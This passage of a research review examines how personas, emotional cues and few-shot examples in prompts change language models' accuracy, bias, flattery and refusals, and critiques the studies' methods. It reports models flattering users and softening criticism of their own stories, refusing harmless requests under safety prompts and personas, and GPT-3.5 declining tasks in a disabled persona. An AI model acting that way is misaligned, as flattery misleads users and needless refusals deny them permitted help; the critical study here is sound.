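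Hu and colleagues measured quality with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, and had another model, Qwen3-32B, rate the answers from 1 to 10. When the prompt used the long version of the matching expert role, ratings rose by 0.65 for extracting information from a text, 0.60 for science and technology questions and 0.40 for reasoning. They also rose for writing and role-play. Ratings fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics.

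On the 14,042 multiple-choice questions of MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest persona and 66.3% with the longest. Even with the five-token persona, the model answered about 500 fewer questions correctly, which is far too many to be noise.

These figures seem to describe only one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy without a persona appears elsewhere in the paper as 71.7%. A second set of results for that model shows a gain of only 0.20 for extraction and a loss of 0.85 for the humanities. Each category has only ten questions, so this variation isn't surprising. The rating for coding had a margin of error of 0.58 without a persona and about 1.0 with one, so the loss of 0.65 could easily be chance.

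Hu and colleagues argue that a persona strengthens the skills a model learns in later training (format, tone and refusing harmful requests) but interferes with the facts and logic it learns in base training. In one example, a writing persona turned a two-sentence request for feedback on a report into an email with a subject line and a numbered list of points, and the rating rose from 7 to 9. In another, Mistral 7B was asked for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but with a mathematician persona it began counting the wrong outcomes, and its rating fell from 9 to 1.5.

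The explanation fits Qwen2.5-7B quite well, but it fits the other models less well. The table gives the average MT-Bench rating and MMLU accuracy for the five models with full results. "Any persona" is the average over all twelve personas.

| Model | MT-Bench, no persona | Any persona | Matching expert | MMLU, no persona | Any persona | Matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.56 | 7.61 | 7.53 | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
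| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.23 | 7.42 | 7.46 | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.74 | 7.36 | 7.16 | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 6.51 | 6.75 | 6.73 | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.73 | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

Mistral's results were close to the opposite of what the explanation predicts. With the matching expert persona, its ratings fell in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing, role-play and extraction, which personas should have helped. Its role-play rating fell from 8.60 to 7.05, while its accuracy on MMLU, the knowledge test, fell by only 1.4 points, the smallest loss in the table.

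The two reasoning models pose a different problem. Personas are supposed to hurt coding, but R1-Distill-Qwen's coding rating rose from 5.10 to 6.55 with the software engineer persona and to 6.33 with the average persona. Hu and colleagues argue that DeepSeek-R1's output is full of reasoning, code and science problems, so any long context triggers the kind of reasoning these models were trained on. That is plausible, and it would explain why an unrelated persona worked about as well as a matching one, but it would also mean that expertise isn't what helps. Nor does it explain why the same model's mathematics rating fell from 8.25 to 7.55 with the mathematician persona. The study didn't include neutral text of the same length, which would have been a good test of the idea.

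Some of the MMLU losses are also hard to explain as lost knowledge. With the helpful assistant persona, Llama's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The same persona lowered its accuracy on the group of miscellaneous subjects only from 74.2% to 68.0%. Hu and colleagues scored these questions by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, so the persona may have pushed Llama towards one letter.

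The long personas also contain instructions. The data extraction expert, for example, includes requests for clean tables and lists and a warning never to invent information. Giving a model the same instructions without "You are a data extraction specialist" would show how much the role itself adds.

PRISM is a way to keep the gains from personas and avoid the losses. For each of many practice questions, a model compares its own answers with and without a persona. PRISM then trains a small add-on to imitate the persona answers that won, and a switch that turns the add-on off when it is unlikely to help. Across all the tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 71.8 out of 100 without a persona, 72.2 with the matching expert prompt and 73.5 with PRISM. The switch used the add-on for only about 6% of MMLU questions. Because PRISM requires training, it isn't available to someone who can only change the prompt.

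### Praise, blame and anger

Benchmark tests usually put emotional cues before the question, but in conversation people more often react to an answer they have already received. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) studied such reactions in *How Human is AI?*. Participants used GPT-4o to write a public statement of about 400 words for a toy company whose product had made children ill, then asked the model twice to improve it. They were randomly assigned to praise the model, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral when asking for improvements. Four raters scored how much the statement had improved, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (substantially).

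| Tone | Mean rated improvement | *p* against neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.84 | |
| Praise | 3.70 | 0.007 |
| Anger | 3.53 | 0.036 |
| Blame | 3.32 | 0.257 |

Praise raised ratings by about two thirds of a standard deviation, a large gain compared with any in the benchmark tests. Answer length didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the raters weren't simply rewarding longer answers.

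However, there are reasons to be careful with this finding. Bernays and colleagues recruited 200 people, then excluded 64 for not following the instructions to request the statement and two for failing an attention check. The final sample was 131, below the minimum of 148 they had calculated they needed. Losing a third of the participants after random assignment can leave groups that differ in more than tone. The paper also reports 389 observations in total, but the two tasks it lists have 268 and 132, which add up to 400.

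People wrote their own prompts, so an angry participant may also have said more about what was wrong with the statement. Bernays and colleagues adjusted for the length of the prompts but not for their content. The raters didn't know which group a statement came from, but the research assistants checked whether participants had expressed the right emotion. If the same people did both the rating and the checking, they would have seen the tone of the prompts. The scores measure improvement, not final quality, so a weak first draft could lead to a high score.

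In a second task, the participants asked whether the company should warn its customers, at the risk of collapse and 200 lost jobs, or stay silent. GPT-4o itself then scored how much each answer stressed the public's interest and the company's. According to the paper's abstract, anger made the model put less weight on the company and blame made it put more on the public. But in the results section, anger lowered the emphasis on the public interest from 3.36 to 2.65, and blame lowered the emphasis on the company from 1.78 to 1.08.

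Neither result is strong, since the overall differences between the four groups just missed significance (*p* = 0.053 and 0.056). GPT-4o must also have given some scores below 1, although the scale was meant to run from 1 to 5. The answers after blame have a mean of 1.08 and a standard deviation of 0.99, but scores between 1 and 5 with that mean can't have a standard deviation higher than about 0.56.

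Afterwards, the participants wrote an email to a subordinate who had forgotten a safety test. Raters found more negative emotion in the emails of people who had blamed the model (2.21) than in those of people who had praised it (1.38). This effect on users may be more important than the effect on the model's output.

Skierkowska, Kurowski and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Effects of Emotionally Valenced Feedback Prompts on LLM Response Style*, tested praise and criticism in Polish. They gave three models 42 everyday questions, followed by messages such as "Great answer! Keep it up!" or "Check the facts before answering!", and compared the answers before and after. Whether answers became longer or shorter depended on the model, not on whether the feedback was praise or criticism. After praise, GPT-4o mini's answers became 39 words shorter on average and Phi-4's 52 words shorter, while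 Mistral Small's became 24 words longer. After criticism, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 again wrote less, and Mistral Small wrote 42 words more.

In a survey of 50 people, participants preferred the answer after praise in 140 judgements and the one before it in 73, and saw no difference in 37. The figures for criticism were 128, 71 and 48. But the study had no neutral follow-up message, so the second answer might have been better whatever the user said. Criticism that asks for a fact check combines an instruction with an emotional cue.

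Emotional cues also affect the tone of answers. In *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025), GPT-4 often gave reassuring answers to negative prompts. On sensitive topics such as crime, its answers were nearly the same whatever the tone of the question. The study used GPT-4 to label the tone of its own answers, so the labels could share the model's biases.

*Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* scored answers on seven qualities, including accuracy, depth, coherence and creativity, and found that neutral prompts gave more consistent results than supportive or threatening ones. For a company that needs predictable answers, the extra variation is a drawback even where the average stays the same.

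### Sample texts as a guide to style

In mathematics, few-shot examples seem to have worked mainly by showing the format. Personal style is a harder test of few-shot examples, because most people couldn't describe what makes their own emails sound like them.

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave six models a summary of a person's text and five samples of that person's writing, then asked them to write the full text in the same style. The texts came from 400 journalists, office workers, bloggers and forum users. One program checked whether the model's text and the original had the same author, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, checked whether a human had written the model's text. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with and without the samples.

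| Type of text | Same author, no samples | Same author, five samples | Human, no samples | Human, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93.9% | 97.4% | 0.4% | 20.5% |
| Emails | 86.0% | 96.4% | 1.9% | 54.3% |
| Forum posts | 53.3% | 65.9% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Blogs | 10.4% | 21.3% | 0.8% | 18.7% |

The samples helped with every type of text. But the high scores for news are weak evidence about style, since the program accepted 94% of the articles as the same author's work even when the model had never seen that author's writing. The summary alone must have been enough for a match, probably because journalists tend to stick to their own subjects. Blogs are a better test, and the samples doubled the score there, but only to about one in five. GPTZero's results also depend on the model. It almost never classified GPT-4o's texts as human, except for 17% of the emails.

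Going from two samples to ten hardly changed the results. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text, which helps when a model has to pick a label, made the results worse. Averaged over three models, a program that named five likely authors for each email included the right one 69% of the time when the samples were random and 36% when they were on the same topic. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on one topic show too little of how a person writes.

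Newer models haven't solved this. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six of them, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They chose the 100 most consistent writers out of 2,144 Amazon reviewers, which should have made the task easier. The models saw three reviews by each writer and had to review a different type of product in the same style. Gupta and Ishihara turned each text into a vector and counted a new review as a success if its distance from the samples was under 0.265. Two reviews by the same person were typically 0.20 apart, and two by different people 0.37.

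Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, and the two GPT models and DeepSeek 3.2 never did. Reviews by Grok, the GPT models and DeepSeek were on average 0.44 to 0.49 away from the samples, which is further apart than reviews by two unrelated people. A longer prompt with explicit advice on imitating style made little difference for most models.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Across the 100 authors, 743 of its sentences matched one in the samples exactly, compared with 58 exact matches between two sets of reviews by the same person. When the prompt strongly forbade copying, there were still 690. Gupta and Ishihara also looked for partial copies with the Jaccard score, which compares the sets of three-word sequences *A* and *B* in two sentences:

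$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

One reviewer wrote "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini repeated the sentence with "the developers" in place of "fitbit". The two sentences share five of their ten distinct three-word sequences, giving a score of 0.5. A model that copies sentences from its examples can score best on a measure of style imitation, so anyone who puts samples in a prompt should check for copying.

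In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked 28 writers from creative writing programmes and three models from 2024 to imitate 50 well-known authors. Writers and models received the same 20 excerpts, description of the author's style and summary of what the new passage should contain. The writers then compared pairs of passages, never their own, without knowing which one a model had written. They preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases.

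Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, give results for what seems to be the same experiment with more general readers, 516 in all. They also trained GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, a method called fine-tuning. They report odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Since readers had to pick one of the two, a share *p* of choices for the AI passage gives

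$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The square makes preferences look stronger than they are. An odds ratio of 0.13 means that readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, although it looks like a nearly eightfold preference for human writing. The table shows all the ratios as shares.

| Readers and question | AI passage chosen, 20 excerpts in the prompt | AI passage chosen, after fine-tuning |
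|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, better writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better writing | 57% | 70% |

The 82.7% in the other paper is higher than the 73% implied here, probably because that figure is based on majority votes. If three judges each independently prefer the human passage 73% of the time, a majority will prefer it about 82% of the time.

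Neither paper tested the models without the excerpts, so the results can't show how much the excerpts helped. But 20 excerpts conveyed much less of an author's style than fine-tuning on all the author's books, which took 583 times as many tokens. Clichés were part of the difference. With excerpts in the prompt, cliché density explained about 16% of the link between how recognisable a passage was as AI writing and how much the trained writers disliked it, but it explained almost none after fine-tuning.

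The general readers had no such objection to the prompted passages, and they agreed much less with one another. Their agreement on the quality of the writing was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Studies of whether a prompt improves writing may therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether the raters are writers or members of the public.

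## Effects on bias, flattery and refusal

A prompt component can change answers in ways that accuracy scores and quality ratings don't capture. A role instruction can introduce stereotypes, and an emotional cue can make a model agree too readily. Either can also change which requests the model refuses.

### Demographic personas in 2023

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave four models 19 personas, such as a physically disabled person, an atheist and a lifelong Republican. They tested each persona on 24 datasets, most of them MMLU subjects, with three wordings of the role instruction and three runs per wording. Their baseline was the persona "Human", with which the models did about as well as they did with no persona.

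The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was on average 33% less accurate, in relative terms, when told to answer as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. The gap was significant on 23 of the 24 datasets. When asked outright whether disabled people are worse at mathematics, GPT-3.5 rejected the idea, but 58% of its errors in the disabled role were refusals that cited the persona's supposed limits. The rest were ordinary wrong answers, which would be harder for a user to trace to the persona. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes had little effect.

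The role instructions were partly responsible for this, since one included the requirement that responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". To follow it, a model has to decide what a disabled person knows about chemistry, but the assumption that they know less came from the model.

The study's overall counts of biased personas are less convincing than these examples. A persona counted as biased if accuracy fell significantly on at least one of the 24 datasets. This happened for 80% of personas with this version of GPT-3.5 and 42% with GPT-4-Turbo. If each test had a 2.5% chance of falsely showing a drop, about 45% of harmless personas would show at least one in 24 tests, so the GPT-4-Turbo figure may be mostly noise.

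*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) measured hurtful language in GPT-3.5's replies under 90 personas. An automatic tool scored the replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (very toxic). The score was 0.11 without a persona and 0.62 for "a bad person", and similar personas account for the often-quoted sixfold increase. Journalists, with an average of 0.29, are a better example of an unwanted effect, because a user who asks for a bad person can expect toxic replies. Even the journalist figure is high partly because most of the prompts asked for something negative about a group or topic, and because the team reported the most toxic of five replies.

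Refusals can also depend on small differences in how a prompt names a group. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that Gemma 7B refused 28.73% of prompts when given the persona of a "black person" but 3.00% when given that of an "african-american person". They also tested questions about stories with missing details, which a model might fill in with a stereotype and where the right answer is often "unknown". Models given a persona were generally less biased against that persona's group but also less accurate on questions about it. When the story didn't say who was involved, the models tended to name the persona's group, often in ways that contradicted the stereotype.

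### Newer models

Some model families have become less likely to refuse outright when given a demographic persona. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 personas on 16 open models with three harmless classification tasks. The table shows how often some of the models refused to rate how offensive a text was.

| Family | Earlier model | Later model |
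|---|---|---|
| Llama | 87.4% (Llama 2 13B) | 0.1% (Llama 3.2 3B) |
| Qwen | 17.3% (Qwen1.5 32B) | 0% (Qwen2.5 32B) |
| Gemma | 0.2% (Gemma 7B) | 13.2% (Gemma 2 9B) |

Llama 2 13B refused about 75% of the time without a persona, so the persona wasn't the main cause of its refusals. Gemma 2 9B almost never refused without one. Across the whole experiment, the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt.

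These prompts differ from ordinary role instructions because, at least for the logic task, they contained questions such as whether a given kind of person would classify a text in a certain way. Declining to guess what a Black person would think is arguably reasonable. The program that counted refusals also included any reply that began with "No,", which could be a normal answer to such a question.

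Personas still affect performance in newer models. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B as agents carrying out multi-step tasks. Scores for database queries and computer commands changed little, but DeepSeek-V3's score in a card game fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when its persona was a person from Africa.

It is hard to tell how much of this is stereotyping. Each persona came with a scripted exchange of two messages, which the baseline left out, so the extra text alone may have lowered scores. All six personas based on race or origin lowered the card-game scores of GPT-4o mini and Qwen3, which fits that explanation. Of the six, the white persona gave Qwen3 its lowest score (37.9, against 61.7 without a persona) but DeepSeek-V3 its highest (77.0).

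Cao and colleagues also attribute GPT-4o mini's weaker results on household tasks with a male persona to a stereotype about domestic work. The scores on this test all differ by multiples of two points, which suggests that it had only 50 tasks, so the gap between the male and female personas would be about five tasks.

Personas have a smaller effect on how well models predict people's judgements. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), personas that matched the people whose labels the models had to predict hardly changed the accuracy of GPT-OSS and Mistral Medium, and always lowered that of Qwen3-32B. All three models predicted older people's labels much better than younger people's, with or without a persona, so leaving out the role instruction doesn't make a model unbiased.

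Later training can also strengthen the influence of a persona on opinions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compared base models with their trained versions on questions with two possible answers, A and B. They measured the effect of changing one attribute, such as tolerance for risk, as

$$d = \log\frac{p(A \mid v_1)}{p(B \mid v_1)} - \log\frac{p(A \mid v_2)}{p(B \mid v_2)}$$

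where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two values of the attribute. If the model chooses A 73% of the time as a risk-taker and 50% of the time as a cautious person, *d* is about 1. In OLMo-3, the first stage of instruction training increased the size of these effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task. The effect of gender shrank in all three tasks, so a general rise in sensitivity to personas doesn't mean that every stereotype gets stronger.

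### Flattery under emotional cues

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, report that positive cues made GPT-4o mini more accurate and less toxic but also more sycophantic. They wrote 17 cues expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity and rated each one's intensity from 1 to 10. GPT-4o mini then used these as examples to write 415 more.

To check the cues, the team had GPT-4o mini identify the emotion in each one, and had both the model and two people rate its intensity as low, medium or high. The team put the cues on which the model and the people agreed into a separate "Gold Dataset", but the results for individual emotions come from the unfiltered cues.

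The gains in accuracy are too small to support the claim. On factual questions, encouraging cues written by people raised accuracy from 91% to 93%, the largest gain from any kind of cue. Accuracy without a cue varied by more than that between comparisons, from 89% to 93%.

The claim about toxicity is even weaker. Angry cues produced the largest drop, from 0.2915 to 0.2860 on a scale from 0 to 1. Patel and colleagues also write that GPT-4o mini rated "each prompt" with and without the cue, so the scores may describe the prompts rather than the model's answers.

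In the flattery test, GPT-4o mini commented on arguments, mathematics solutions and poems, with and without a cue. The same model then chose the more positive reply in each pair. A score of 0.5 means the cue made no difference, and a higher score means it made the replies more positive.

| Cue | Arguments | Mathematics | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, written by people | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Joy, written by the model | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
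| Encouragement, written by people | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Encouragement, written by the model | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Anger, written by people | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Anger, written by the model | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Insecurity, written by people | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Insecurity, written by the model | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Joyful and encouraging cues that GPT-4o mini wrote itself made its replies more positive in all three areas, but three of the six scores for the human-written versions are below 0.5. A more positive reply isn't necessarily flattery, since a model may answer a cheerful message cheerfully and still point out every mistake in the solution. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the cues, answered them and judged the answers, and the study has no significance tests, so at most it suggests that this model replies more warmly to happy messages it wrote itself.

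*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on posts from two Reddit forums, presented either as somebody else's story or as the user's own. Because the content was the same, any difference in a model's verdict showed how much it was adjusting to the user. The models consistently softened or withheld criticism when the story was the user's own.

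Emotional context made this worse, often because the models became non-committal rather than openly agreeing. A measure that only compares how positive the replies are could miss this, which may be one reason insecurity scored so low in the table.

### Refusals of harmful and harmless requests

In the PRISM study, Hu and colleagues also tested a long "safety monitor" persona on Qwen2.5-7B. It raised refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts that try to get harmful answers, from 53.2% to 70.9%. The set has only 79 prompts, so the increase is 14 refusals. The five-token version ("You are a safety monitor.") added half as many. Like the study's other long personas, the long version includes instructions, so the role itself may account for only part of the increase.

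The effect varied considerably by model and benchmark. The table shows refusal rates for the three ordinary instruction-tuned models, without a persona and with the matching expert persona. The baseline here includes each model's default system prompt, if it has one, which is why Qwen's rate without a persona is slightly above 53.2%.

| Model | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
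| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.0% → 66.8% | 55.7% → 69.6% | 63.2% → 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5% → 79.0% | 19.0% → 29.1% | 73.2% → 77.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.5% → 96.0% | 68.4% → 68.4% | 93.6% → 97.8% |

The two small reasoning models refused almost no requests, with or without a persona. Hu and colleagues think training on DeepSeek-R1's output erased the models' safety training. But they also cut off every reply at 256 tokens, when a reasoning model may still be reasoning, so they could have missed some refusals.

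Hu and colleagues didn't measure whether the persona also made the models refuse harmless requests, although the long persona includes an instruction to avoid unnecessary refusals. All the prompts in their safety tests were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

A test with a different safety prompt suggests the drawback can be substantial. In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wrote a long system prompt for refusing dangerous requests in a supportive way, for instance by suggesting a helpline. They tested Qwen3.5-27B on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that look similar, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program.

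With the safety prompt, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 59.0% to 78.5%, and refusals of safe ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. The model refused 39 more unsafe requests and 27 more safe ones. Ordinary requests rarely look as dangerous as the safe ones in XSTest, so mistaken refusals should be much rarer in daily use. But the XSTest rates may be realistic for a service that handles questions about medicines or self-harm.

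The plain role instruction "You are a helpful assistant" had a much smaller effect, with refusal rates of 63.0% for unsafe requests and 12.4% for safe ones. Compared with this short prompt, the long one lowered accuracy by five points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, but left accuracy on MMLU about the same.

Playing a character can make a model worse at deciding which requests to refuse. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3, the personas of eight fictional characters. At the start of a conversation, the models followed more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than they did without a persona. Over more than 100 rounds of conversation, refusals of harmful requests rose towards the level without a persona. When the conversation was about the character, refusals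 of harmless requests rose too. Some of the characters are villains, so these results may not apply to personas such as a lawyer or a teacher.

### One-sided examples and stated opinions

Few-shot examples can also push a model towards refusing. The safety prompt by Barmina and colleagues includes two examples with responses for each of five kinds of risk. If all ten show the model declining, they could teach it that declining is the normal reply, even though the prompt also tells it to treat educational questions as harmless. Barmina and colleagues didn't test the prompt without its examples, so it's unclear how many of the mistaken refusals the examples caused.

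GPT-3 was biased towards labels that appeared often in the examples it was given, so the same could happen with judgements. Someone who shows a model four sample job applications, all rejected, might get more rejections than the new applicants deserve. A one-sided set of examples could also look like a deliberate instruction to be strict.

Opinions can influence answers more directly. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) summarises several studies of this effect. In 2024, Laban and colleagues found that adding "Are you sure?" can make a model abandon a correct answer. EmotionPrompt used the same question as an encouraging phrase. In a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, a user's opinion could override what the model knew, whether or not the user claimed to be an expert. First-person opinions had a stronger effect than third-person ones. An example that includes the prompt writer's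 own view might therefore have more influence than one that attributes the view to someone else, but these studies tested opinions about the question itself, not opinions inside examples.

Zhou and colleagues studied how examples interact with personas. They estimated how training had changed the influence of each persona attribute, then tested whether those estimates held under a different prompt. When they changed the wording, new estimates gave better predictions than the original ones in all six pairs of models. The original estimates were still useful in four of the six pairs when only the examples changed. The standard prompt used four balanced examples, so the results provide little evidence about one-sided sets.

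## What developers recommend and what automatic prompt search selects

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish guides to prompting the models they sell. Their staff see many customers' prompts succeed and fail, and they can test their models on a scale that few outsiders can afford. But the guides rarely include results, so they are good evidence of what a developer believes about its models and weaker evidence that the belief is right. Most guides are undated, and the best clue to their age is which models they name.

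### Advice on roles

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1, recommends putting a role in the system prompt because it "focuses Claude's behavior and tone". The sample role is one sentence about a helpful coding assistant that specialises in Python. An older Anthropic page claimed that a role could "significantly boost Claude's performance" in complex work such as legal analysis, and encouraged developers to try very specific roles, such as a data scientist who analyses customers for Fortune 500 companies. The current guide makes no such claim about accuracy. Its advice is therefore closer to the benchmark results, but Anthropic gives no reason for the change and cites no tests for either version.

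OpenAI's general guide suggests opening the developer's message with an "Identity" part that covers the assistant's purpose, communication style and goals. One sample prompt for building websites begins "You are a world class web developer". OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends short personality instructions to shape how the assistant sounds, but warns against using them to make up for unclear goals. The newest guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, has no advice on roles. Its sample prompts describe the writing the developer wants, such as which terms to use and what the reader already knows. OpenAI may have decided that roles matter little for these models, but the guide covers only behaviours that its staff had noticed, so the omission may not reflect a view on roles.

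Google's *Prompt design strategies*, which covers Gemini 3, tells developers to put any role in the system instruction or at the start of the user's prompt. Google's *Prompting best practices* (2026), written for office workers, lists persona as one of four parts of a prompt, along with context, format and task.

Google Cloud also warns that Gemini 3 follows an assigned persona so closely that it sometimes ignores other instructions. This fits the experiment in which models with a persona met far fewer of a task's constraints. The warning is one of the more believable statements in the guides, since a company has little to gain from publicizing a fault in its own model.

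### Advice on emphasis and emotion

None of the three companies' current guides recommends emotional cues. Google tells developers to avoid "overly persuasive language" with Gemini 3. Anthropic suggests explaining why an instruction matters. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. Unlike "This is very important to my career", this explanation gives the model information it can apply to other symbols.

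Developers now recommend less emphatic wording, as models have become better at following instructions. Anthropic advises replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...", because Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models and may use the tool too often. OpenAI recommends keeping words like ALWAYS and NEVER for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules.

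The best-documented case comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* includes its earlier guide to GPT-5, which describes how Cursor adapted a prompt that told the model to "Be THOROUGH when gathering information". The line had helped older models, but GPT-5 was already thorough, and on small tasks the line often made it search repeatedly for things it already knew. After Cursor softened the wording, the model made better decisions about when to search. The guide gives no figures, so this is a report of experience, but it explains how a phrase that helps one model can make its successor perform worse.

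The companies don't always follow their own advice. OpenAI's prompt for testing GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, told the model that "the user is very patient and prioritizes correctness above all else", which is close to an emotional cue. Google's sample prompt for agents begins "You are a very strong reasoner and planner". Google says researchers found that the prompt improved results on agent benchmarks, but doesn't say by how much or which part of the long prompt was responsible.

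OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, for a model from April 2025, is unusual in giving numbers. In internal tests, adding three reminders to the prompt raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%". The first reminder opened with "You are an agent" and told the model to keep going until it had solved the problem. The second told it to look things up with its tools instead of guessing, and the third told it to plan before each step.

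It isn't clear whether this means 20 percentage points or a 20% relative gain. OpenAI's best score with the model was 55%. If that score includes the full gain, the model would have scored about 35% without the reminders if the gain was in percentage points, or about 46% if it was relative. Either would be a large effect. But the reminders changed what the model did, such as when it stopped, and OpenAI didn't test "You are an agent" on its own.

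The same guide has a sample prompt full of capitals, including "THE PROBLEM CAN DEFINITELY BE SOLVED WITHOUT THE INTERNET." Yet OpenAI advises developers to start without capitals, bribes or tips and to add them only if a prompt needs them.

### Advice on examples

The guides recommend few-shot examples most strongly, though they differ on the details. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and says they also improve accuracy. It recommends using a few that resemble the real task and cover unusual cases. An older Anthropic page recommended three to five and said "More examples = better performance", which the over-prompting studies contradict. The current guide omits that claim.

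In its prompting guide, Google recommends always including examples but warns that too many can make the model copy them too closely. In one demonstration, Gemini had to choose the better of two explanations of how snow forms, and it picked the longer one because it had more detail. When the prompt included two solved examples that favoured the shorter explanation, Gemini picked the shorter one, although the prompt never mentioned length. The examples showed it what the developer meant by "best" without adding to its knowledge of snow.

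Google's advice is inconsistent on whether examples can replace instructions. According to the Gemini guide, developers can remove the instructions if the examples are clear enough, but Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* recommends always including clear instructions too. The second approach is safer because a model may infer the wrong rule from a few examples. OpenAI's pages also differ on where to put examples. Its general guide usually puts them in the developer message, while *Prompting* puts them in the user message.

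The companies give different advice for reasoning models. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, which focuses on the 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few only if the output has complex requirements. Any mismatch between the examples and the instructions may produce poor results. The guide also calls the instruction "think step by step" unnecessary for these models and sometimes harmful.

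Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* presents examples as a way to make Gemini's reasoning models more accurate. Its demonstration prompt contains two solved questions, about the tallest mountain and the largest ocean, followed by a question about the longest river. Gemini's output is "Amazon River", in the same short form as the examples. Most reference works name the Nile, so the demonstration is better evidence that examples affect format than that they improve accuracy.

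Anthropic also recommends worked examples for reasoning models, each laid out as a problem, a method and the expected answer. These examples are shorter than the full solutions that lowered scores in the tests on small open reasoning models, so the advice may not conflict with those results. None of the three companies publishes a comparison that would show whether it does.

### How a program searches for a prompt

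OpenAI's GPT-5 guide describes a way to improve a failed prompt, in which a developer shows it to the model, describes the desired behaviour, and asks which phrases to add or delete. According to OpenAI, several users have put such revisions into their products. The model only predicts that its revision will work better, whereas automatic prompt optimisation measures how well each candidate prompt performs.

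The developer first collects questions with known answers and splits them into a search set and a held-out set that the search never uses. A program then produces candidate prompts. For instructions, it usually asks a language model to write new versions, often after showing it earlier versions with their scores. For examples, it can run the model on questions from the search set and keep the correct answers, with their reasoning, as few-shot examples in the model's own style.

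Next, the program scores each candidate on the search set and keeps the best. If *P* is the set of candidates, $x_i$ a question, $y_i$ its known answer, *f* the model's reply and *s* the scoring rule, it picks

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p \in P}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(f(p, x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Automatic prompt search can only try a fraction of the possible prompts. There are 50 × 49 × 48 = 117,600 ways to choose and order three examples from 50 correct answers, even before changing the instructions. Search programs therefore sample prompts at random or use earlier scores to predict which ones are promising.

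The last step is to test the winning prompt on the held-out questions. Its search score is almost always too high, because picking the highest score favors prompts that did well partly by chance. The same effect made the best of eleven emotional phrases look better than it was.

### What the searches chose

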